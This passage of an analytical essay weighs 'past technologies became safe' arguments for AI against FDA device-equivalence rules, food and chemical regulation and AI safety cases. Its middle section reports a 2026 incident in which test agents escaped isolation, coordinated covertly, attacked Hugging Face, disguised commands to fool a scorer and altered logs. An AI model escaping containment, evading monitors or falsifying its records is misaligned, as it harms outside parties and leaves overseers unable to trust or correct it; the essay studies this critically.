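If rules helped make earlier technologies safe, perhaps the rules we already have will do the same for AI. Los thinks this reply is partly right. Rules against discrimination apply to a bank whether a clerk or an algorithm turns a customer down, and he mentions that people refused credit have a right to an explanation in either case.

He gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, AI will probably behave in new ways that the people who wrote existing rules did not have in mind. Second, some attempts to regulate algorithms have failed. He cites Meta's post-recommendation system, which promoted radical content. Third, it is unclear who would enforce the rules. In the European Union, for example, the responsible body could be an industry regulator, an IT-security agency or a new AI authority, and businesses may have to satisfy more than one of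 them.

His first reason seems the strongest. A rule against unfair lending doesn't stop an AI system from breaking into a computer network, and although hacking is a crime, a law that punishes people after the event may not deter a machine. The Meta example is weaker, because a harmful product shows that a rule failed only if a rule prohibited the harm. The overlap between regulators could burden businesses without making anyone less safe.

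Los also calls it confirmation bias to say without argument that current rules are fine. This may be just an unsupported assumption rather than confirmation bias, but the speaker still has to support it. The speaker could name the rule that covers each harm people fear from AI and show that somebody can detect a breach in time. This would be an argument about AI and its regulators, so the speaker would no longer be inferring safety from the history of trains and radio.

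### Finding safe designs by trial and error

The best defence of the safety-record argument accepts that many technologies were dangerous at first. The commenter to whom Los replied with his airship argument says there are far more wrong ways to build something than right ones, and people found the right ones through systematic trial. Fire has escaped from engines many times and burned all types of vehicle. Engineers responded with better engines, firewalls and fire-suppression systems, which even fighter jets carry despite the extra weight.

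This partly answers the charge of survivorship bias. Dangerous designs are missing from today's roads and airports because people learned from them and replaced them. If the same process works for AI, its dangerous versions will disappear too. But the conclusion is now that AI will become safe after some failures, so a listener also needs to know how bad those failures could be.

LeCun makes this kind of argument when he draws on the history of jet engines. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he rejects the idea that somebody will turn on a superintelligent system and immediately lose control of it. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and filling it with a thousand people without testing it. Airliners became very safe, he says, through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added that this process of trial and error had killed thousands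 of passengers.

LeCun doesn't claim that AI can avoid such harm. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about his views, quotes him as saying that slight mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. He also thinks it is too early to ask for the details of how to make AI safe. TechSpot reports that he told the BBC this was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. But a turbojet couldn't hurt anyone in 1930, so the comparison is reassuring only if developers find the faults in a dangerous AI system while it can still do little damage.

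Trial and error has made technologies safe under four conditions:

1. People can see the failures.
2. They can survive them.
3. They can trace each failure to its cause.
4. They have time to repair the cause before a worse failure, and they use that time.

An engine fire is easy to see, but leaded petrol poisoned children for decades before most people noticed. An AI system could also hide its own faults. The commenter who gave the engine example says deception is such a problem because people might find a serious flaw late and then have to clean up the damage.

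People also have to survive a technology's failures to learn from them. The commenter's worst case for fire is that "you burn down Chicago", and people rebuilt Chicago. Suppose engineers need to learn from 20 serious failures before a new technology is safe. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that humanity can't recover from, the chance of getting through all 20 is 98 per cent. With a 1 in 100 chance each time, that falls to 82 per cent. At that rate, learning from failures is a serious risk, even though most of them can be repaired.

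If people misidentify the cause of a harm, they may correct the wrong thing. AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified crops rose in many European countries after mad cow disease, though it warns that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly. The disease had spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, a practice that has little to do with genetic modification.

Making a technology safer after an accident takes time and agreement. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil in Alaska, and a law passed the next year began to phase in double hulls for tankers. The slow change was workable because the tankers of 1995 were not much more dangerous than those of 1989. Even a severe disaster doesn't guarantee a response. AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on virus research after COVID-19, which killed millions of people and may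 have come from a laboratory. People still disagree about the pandemic's cause.

The commenter also lists what would have to be true for trial and error to fail with AI. People would have to build a system that has a massive advantage over them and runs fast enough on computers they can make. The system would have to get enough resources to overpower people, and people and other AI systems would have to be unable to stop it, unless it tricked people into supporting it. The commenter has doubts about several of these steps, partly because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, but is most worried that an AI could trick people into supporting it.

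### The argument from checkpoints

Another reason for confidence is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it causes a catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument and reconstruct it from several people's remarks. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans, because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

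Simplified a little, the argument is:

- Premise 1: A superintelligent AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
- Premise 2: These include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
- Premise 3: At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
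- Conclusion: People can prevent superintelligent AI from threatening their existence by making the right decisions.

Premise 1 is plausible for the decision to build such a system, since it can't threaten anyone if nobody builds it. But the premise covers only superintelligence, so the argument doesn't show that less capable AI is safe. Swoboda and his colleagues also describe how a less capable AI could help somebody make a biological weapon.

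An AI might not have to pass all these checkpoints, which is a problem for premise 2. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into military networks. If so, it wouldn't need anyone to give it resources or weapons. A long list of checkpoints is also less reassuring if they could all fail for the same reason. If five checkpoints each fail to stop a dangerous system one time in five, and the failures are independent, the system gets past all five about one time in 3,000. But if a system that can deceive people at one checkpoint can deceive them at all five, it gets past all five one time in five.

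Premise 3 is true only in a weak sense, because people who don't realize they are at a checkpoint have an opportunity they can't use. According to the paper, people probably couldn't intervene effectively once a superintelligence existed, because it could make copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

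These objections depend on how capable the system is. Even a superintelligence might not overcome every obstacle. A chess program that beats every grandmaster can still lose if it starts without its queen. The later checkpoints may therefore be useful against a system that is only somewhat more capable than people or has few resources.

Swoboda and his colleagues think the decision not to build a superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint. It requires developers to recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, and to agree not to. They doubt that developers will do either, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly, researchers understand little of how the systems work inside, and companies compete with each other. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading AI company joined it.

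Even if all three premises are true, they show only that people can prevent a disaster. A driver can stop at every red light, but we can't infer that he will. To conclude that a disaster is unlikely, a speaker has to show that people usually act when they can prevent one. And if they act because somebody has warned them, the argument is a reason to listen to warnings about AI.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

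An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence on both arguments. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

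OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble long before the attack. In late May a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and began blocking the routes the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

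OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. It then shut down the tests, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It has since tightened the isolation of its test systems and extended its monitoring of what agents do and how they reason. Serious alerts now go to staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

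An optimist can say that the failures were visible and that OpenAI has learned to respond to them. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a company can usually design monitoring that would have caught a failure it has already seen, so the claim does little to show that the monitoring would catch a different one. The outside researchers did not test the claim, because OpenAI's planned repairs were outside their remit.

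People can't learn from failures if they can't trust the records, and a pessimist can point out that agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. The changes were small and meant to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents did alter some of the logs she and her fellow investigators read. Both statements may be true of different logs.

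The incident was survivable. The agents took credentials, some internal data and private code from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. An optimist can add that the main model was a prototype OpenAI did not intend to release, and that the tests ran without many of the safeguards in its products. But LeCun's comparison with jets assumes that testing finds faults before they hurt outsiders, and these tests harmed another company.

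Cotra stresses that she is giving her personal view. She writes that the agents did not try very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company, and fears that this may have been the last clear warning. She also says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She gives no scale for that distance, so this is best read as a statement of how alarmed she is. Her point about hiding is easier to check, because investigators can look for hiding in later incidents.

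OpenAI made some progress in tracing the cause, and its findings give engineers specific things to correct. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and both behaviours became more common during training runs behind the incident. Impossible tasks also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

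The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the underlying causes, which could take weeks or months. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. Whether AI will have investigators with similar powers is relevant to the expectation that it will become safe in the way that airliners did.

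There was enough time to prevent the attack, since agents first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, also argues that people had time to act, and blames the humans who failed to control the agents. Trial and error works only if people notice failures and repair them, so human lapses also count against it, although an optimist can conclude that better management will solve the problem. The repairs in early July closed particular routes but did not remove the agents' tendency to look for others.

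Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar dispute over podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the groups of agents as "civilizations". Critics said this distracted from OpenAI's lax security. The article agrees that OpenAI should answer for what happened, but argues that more people should be extremely concerned about what it means for the future. These views are compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that is also becoming harder to control.

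The decision of 25 July shows that a developer will sometimes stop work on a model. But OpenAI stopped after the damage was done, and it acted alone on its own model, so this is weak evidence that competing companies would agree to stop before building something dangerous. The alert of 27 June is closer to what the checkpoints argument needs, but staff let the test continue when they could have intervened.

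Later incidents can help decide between the two readings. If the optimists are right, developers should detect escapes within hours, before any victim does, and the same kind of failure should become rarer as developers correct its causes. If the pessimists are right, agents will keep finding new routes as developers close old ones, and investigators will find more cases of agents hiding what they were doing. Fewer reported incidents would not be enough to show that the optimists are right, because agents might have become better at hiding.

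## How regulators and developers infer safety from earlier products

American law lets manufacturers sell most kinds of regulated medical device without independently demonstrating that each new one is safe. A manufacturer can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which regulators call the predicate. This is close to the safety-record argument with a single past case. A columnist can be vague about how AI resembles the printing press, but a manufacturer has to name the earlier product and defend the comparison to an official who can reject it.

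### The 510(k) route

The route is named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and dates from 1976. A manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), reviewers then work through these questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
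3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, they are substantially equivalent.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
5. If the questions are the same, do acceptable tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

A high-risk device that fails the comparison with an earlier device normally needs premarket approval, a stricter process in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on that comparison.

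In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer wants to sell a knee implant with a different coating from its predicate's. The reviewer asks whether the new coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how firmly the implant stays in place. Both questions applied to the old coating too, so the manufacturer can go on to answer them with tests.

If the new coating is already sold on a hip implant, the manufacturer may use the hip implant's test methods, but it can't rely on the knee implant for the intended use and the hip implant for the technology. The FDA calls this a "split predicate" and rejects it. Good results for knee implants and for the coating in hips don't show how the coating will perform in a knee, which is the same problem Venn's John Smith faced over Madeira.

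To answer questions 2 to 5, the manufacturer must defend exchangeability. Under question 4, it also cannot rely on a predicate's good record if the new device raises a different kind of safety question. Deciding how strictly to apply these questions means choosing a reference class. In its 1986 memo *Premarket Notification Review Program*, FDA warned that if it judged equivalence too broadly, devices with new risks would reach the market without adequate control. Judging it too narrowly would burden manufacturers for no good reason.

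But question 1 is only about whether the predicate is legally on the market, not whether anyone has shown it to be safe.

### Chains of comparison

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. A 1990 law permitted manufacturers to use devices first sold after 1976 as predicates, as well as older ones. A device from 2020 could therefore have been compared with one from 2012, which had been compared with one from 1999, and so on back to a device on sale before the 1976 law. David Challoner, who chaired a committee that reviewed the route for the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called the result "a daisy chain of devices back to '76" (*Common Medical Devices Not Adequately Tested for Safety or Efficacy, Report Says*, Scientific American).

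Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose each device causes 10 per cent more complications than its predicate, an increase too small for the manufacturer's tests to detect. The tenth successor then causes about 2.6 times as many complications as the first device, although each device seemed as safe as its predicate when the two were compared. Complications can also fall along the chain if each manufacturer corrects a fault in its predicate. In either case, the last manufacturer only has to compare its device with its predicate.

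The committee's report, the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), made the more basic criticism that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the individual devices on sale before the 1976 law, and every chain starts from one of them. Expert panels had considered risks only by type of device, to decide how strictly to regulate each type. The committee concluded that, with some exceptions, the 510(k) route isn't intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't be made to do so while the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended replacing the route once the FDA had enough information to design a better one.

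The FDA's 2014 guidance, by contrast, says the agency generally relies in part on its own earlier determination that there is reasonable assurance the predicate is safe and effective. If the committee is right, that earlier determination was usually another comparison, and the chain of comparisons began with a judgement about a type of device.

The committee did not claim that any of the devices on the market were unsafe. It thought doctors' continued use of the old devices gave at least some confidence in them. This reasoning is itself an argument from a safety record, and it works only if people notice harm when it occurs. The committee also found that the data collected on devices after sale were too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, so the confidence can't be very high.

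According to its figures, about 15 per cent of the decided submissions for medium- and high-risk devices in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5 per cent of those devices substantially equivalent. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the comparison is too easy to pass, because manufacturers choose which devices to submit and may send only those they expect to pass.

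### Predicates that manufacturers had recalled

When a device proves faulty, its manufacturer may recall it, either to correct it or to withdraw it. The FDA labels the most serious recalls Class I, meaning those with a high probability of harm to health or death. Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 examined what happens when a manufacturer uses a recalled device as the predicate for a new one.

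The first, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023), analysed 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and were subject to Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It found that 44.1 per cent had used predicates with Class I recalls of their own, and that 48.1 per cent later served as predicates for further devices. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, puts the number with recalled predicates at 56. That is 36 per cent of 156, so the 44.1 per cent seems to refer to a smaller group of about 127 devices.

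The researchers selected all 156 devices because they had been recalled, so the 44.1 per cent doesn't by itself show that a recalled predicate is a bad sign. If 44 per cent of devices without recalls also had recalled predicates, a predicate's recall wouldn't help predict a device's recall. The researchers therefore also estimated how a recalled predicate affects the risk of a later recall, and found the risk "substantially higher".

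In the second study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a predicate are associated with a recall of the new device. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2 per cent more likely than average to be recalled. If the average risk were 10 per cent, theirs would be about 18 per cent, so most would still not be recalled.

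These associations don't show that the comparison caused the problems. Some kinds of device may fail more often than others, and a new pump of a failure-prone kind will tend to have a failure-prone predicate. Still, a recalled predicate gives a regulator reason to examine a new device closely, whether the device has copied a particular fault or just belongs to a risky kind.

The stricter route, premarket approval, may not catch the faults before sale either. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Most of the features observable before sale, including features of the clinical studies, were not significantly associated with later recalls. Mooghali and her colleagues conclude that regulators need to watch devices closely after sale.

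### The FDA's response

Using a recalled device as a predicate is usually legal. The law excludes a predicate only if the FDA removed it from the market on its own initiative or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so those recalls don't trigger the exclusion. Congress would have to close this loophole, according to Joseph Ross of Yale, quoted in Medical Xpress (2023).

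In 2018, before the *JAMA* studies, the FDA announced that it wanted manufacturers to use more modern predicates, and it considered publishing the names of devices cleared by comparison with ones more than ten years old. It dropped the focus on age after reading public comments. An old implant may have years of evidence behind it, while a recent device with software may be better protected against hackers. Everhart and her colleagues found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, which is also evidence against simply preferring new predicates. Perhaps the older predicates had been in use long enough for their faults to appear, or they belonged to simpler kinds of device.

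In September 2023 the FDA published a draft of new advice, FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). It recommends choosing a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- continues to perform safely and as intended;
- has no unresolved safety problem connected with its design or use;
- has never had a recall because of its design.

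To apply the second recommendation, a manufacturer should search the FDA's databases of injuries, deaths and malfunctions. If an infusion pump's batteries have often failed and caused serious injuries, the manufacturer should look for another pump to compare with. If there is none, the manufacturer should explain how its own design deals with the problem.

This advice would make manufacturers defend the premise that question 1 leaves out, that the earlier product has been safe. But it isn't binding, and it doesn't change the legal standard. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on an "Under Construction" list, separate from the guidance the agency planned to publish that year. RAPS (2025) reported in December that device makers and their lobby group had asked the FDA to withdraw three 510(k) draft guidances, which they considered too broad and inconsistent with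 other guidance.

### Genetically modified food

Food regulators use the same phrase, "substantial equivalence", for a different purpose. In 1993 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, proposed assessing a genetically modified food by comparing it with the conventional version. If a modified tomato had the same nutrients and natural toxins as an ordinary tomato, regulators could treat it as equally safe.

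Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticized the idea of "substantial equivalence" in *Nature* in 1999. They objected that nobody had defined how different a food could be and still count as substantially equivalent, and that chemical composition is a poor guide to toxicity. They wanted biological and toxicological tests instead. Defenders replied that the comparison was meant to find the differences that needed testing. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, called the comparison a starting point and not a safety assessment in itself.

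The defenders' version is easier to justify because it uses known differences to decide what to test. In the 1990s, a company developed a soybean containing a gene from the Brazil nut. Researchers therefore knew to test for Brazil nut allergens, and they found that the soybean contained a protein to which people with Brazil nut allergy reacted. The company abandoned the soybean. A general finding that it was much like other soybeans would not have revealed the danger.

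### Read-across for chemicals

Toxicologists call their version of this inference read-across. To avoid testing every chemical on animals, a company may predict the effects of an untested chemical from the test results for a similar one. The European Chemicals Agency expects the company to explain why the structural similarity justifies the prediction and to support that explanation with data.

Methanol and ethanol are chemically similar but differ greatly in toxicity. Their molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, and both are clear liquids that make people drunk. But the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness or death, and ethanol into acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The safety record of wine therefore doesn't show that a glass of methanol is safe to drink.

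The inference is stronger for a chemical that the body quickly splits into two well-tested substances. The company can then predict the chemical's effects from theirs, provided it shows that the split happens before the original chemical can do any damage. A critic can test the argument by checking how fast the chemical splits, since slow splitting would refute it. Membership in the class of "new technologies" provides no such causal connection.

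### AI safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants, and some AI researchers now want developers to write them for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the kinds of argument a safety case can contain.

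One of their examples of inductive reasoning is an argument from earlier products. System X is an updated version of two language models, Y and Z, which people have used safely for over a year. X does at least as well as they do on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so its developer infers that X is safe too. The inference depends on several premises that the example leaves out:

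1. Y and Z did no serious harm, and somebody would have noticed if they had.
2. A year is long enough for any serious harm to appear.
3. The benchmarks measure whatever made Y and Z safe.
4. People will use X for the same purposes, with the same tools and safeguards.
5. X behaves in use as it does in tests.

The third premise is especially doubtful, because an earlier model may have been safe only because it wasn't very capable. Suppose Y refuses 95 per cent of requests for help with hacking, and only 1 per cent of the answers it does give would work. X refuses 98 per cent, which is a better benchmark result, but half of its answers would work. In 2,000 requests, Y would give working help once on average and X would give it 20 times, so X is more dangerous despite its better score.

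There are also fewer past cases than there seem to be. If we count models, there are only two, and Laplace's rule gives a one in four chance that the next will cause serious harm. The developer could instead count millions of harmless conversations, but they were all with Y or Z. They are good evidence about the next conversation with Y, but to apply them to X, the developer has to show that the update changed nothing important, which is the claim a manufacturer has to defend under the 510(k) rules. By the standard of question 4, a model that can now run programs and browse the internet for hours would raise different questions of safety from one that could only chat.

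Lee and colleagues add that "induction cannot guarantee future behaviour", and that confidence in such an inference depends on how representative and comprehensive the tests are. A critic can therefore ask which uses of X the benchmarks left out.

In another of their examples, a developer calls a new model safe because it equals or beats widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This argument is weaker because the models may have little in common besides their scores, and a widely used model isn't necessarily safe. The group's review found that comparative claims often rely on a baseline without stating whether anyone had established that it was safe. The Institute of Medicine had found the same gap at the start of the 510(k) chains.

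Their example of an argument from analogy gives better reasons. A new diagnostic tool has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface has changed. The developer says what is the same and what is different, so a critic can check whether the difference could cause harm. If the old screen warned doctors when the system was unsure and the new one doesn't, the change could matter a great deal. The group warns that such analogies weaken as systems differ more in architecture or context.

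AI also makes it harder to keep the comparison up to date. A knee implant doesn't change after surgery, but many AI products run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. A product can then differ from the version whose record its developer cites, even if the developer has changed nothing. Monitoring after release would help, but at most 10 per cent of the studies in the review linked their safety claims to it.

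Lee and colleagues also tried this kind of comparison on a system that replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. There are no correct scores to compare with, so they claimed only that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. In 200 synthetic cases, two humans were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8 per cent. This supports a claim about consistency, but it doesn't show that the decisions are fair, because two reviewers who share a prejudice against small firms would also agree with each other.

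### When the earlier product turns out to be unsafe

Suppose the FDA clears implant B because it is equivalent to implant A, which has a good record. Five years later, the manufacturer of A recalls it because it breaks inside patients. The original reasoning about B was:

- A is safe enough.
- B is as safe as A.
- So B is safe enough.

The recall shows that the first premise was false, so B's manufacturer can no longer use this argument. It was still an ordinary inductive argument. It passes the test for circularity because, when the FDA cleared B, people could examine A's record and B's likeness to A without knowing how B would turn out.

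B could still be safe, but the second premise now counts against it, because the more closely B resembles A, the more likely it is to have the same fault. How worried B's patients should be depends on why A broke. B is probably unaffected if one factory used a bad batch of metal for A, but it will probably break too if the cause was a shape that both implants share. If investigators think the fault is equally likely to lie in A's factory or in its design, and there is an 80 per cent chance that B shares the relevant part of the design, they should put the chance that B has the fault at about 40 per cent until they learn more.

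B's own record also matters. If surgeons have implanted 50,000 of these devices over those five years and followed the patients carefully, that record may be better evidence of safety than the comparison with A was. A device cleared last month has no such record, so the recall of A leaves it with much less support. If C reached the market by comparison with B, the recall weakens the case for C too, unless B or C has independent evidence of safety.

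A manufacturer who chooses a predicate after its recall already knows that the first premise is in doubt. He may be right that his device is as safe as the recalled one, but this is no reassurance unless he shows that he has removed the fault. His argument still isn't circular, but it would become circular if the recalled device's manufacturer then defended it by pointing out that the FDA had cleared the new one, since the FDA did so on the assumption that the recalled device was acceptable.

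Discovering that an earlier AI model caused harm can also discredit the tests it passed. Suppose investigators find that Y had been giving some users dangerous medical advice all year without anyone noticing. X's developer can no longer use the premise that Y was safe. He also learns that a model can pass the benchmarks and still give dangerous advice, so X's good results are weaker evidence of safety than he thought. Repeating the benchmarks won't repair the argument, so he needs a test that Y would have failed.
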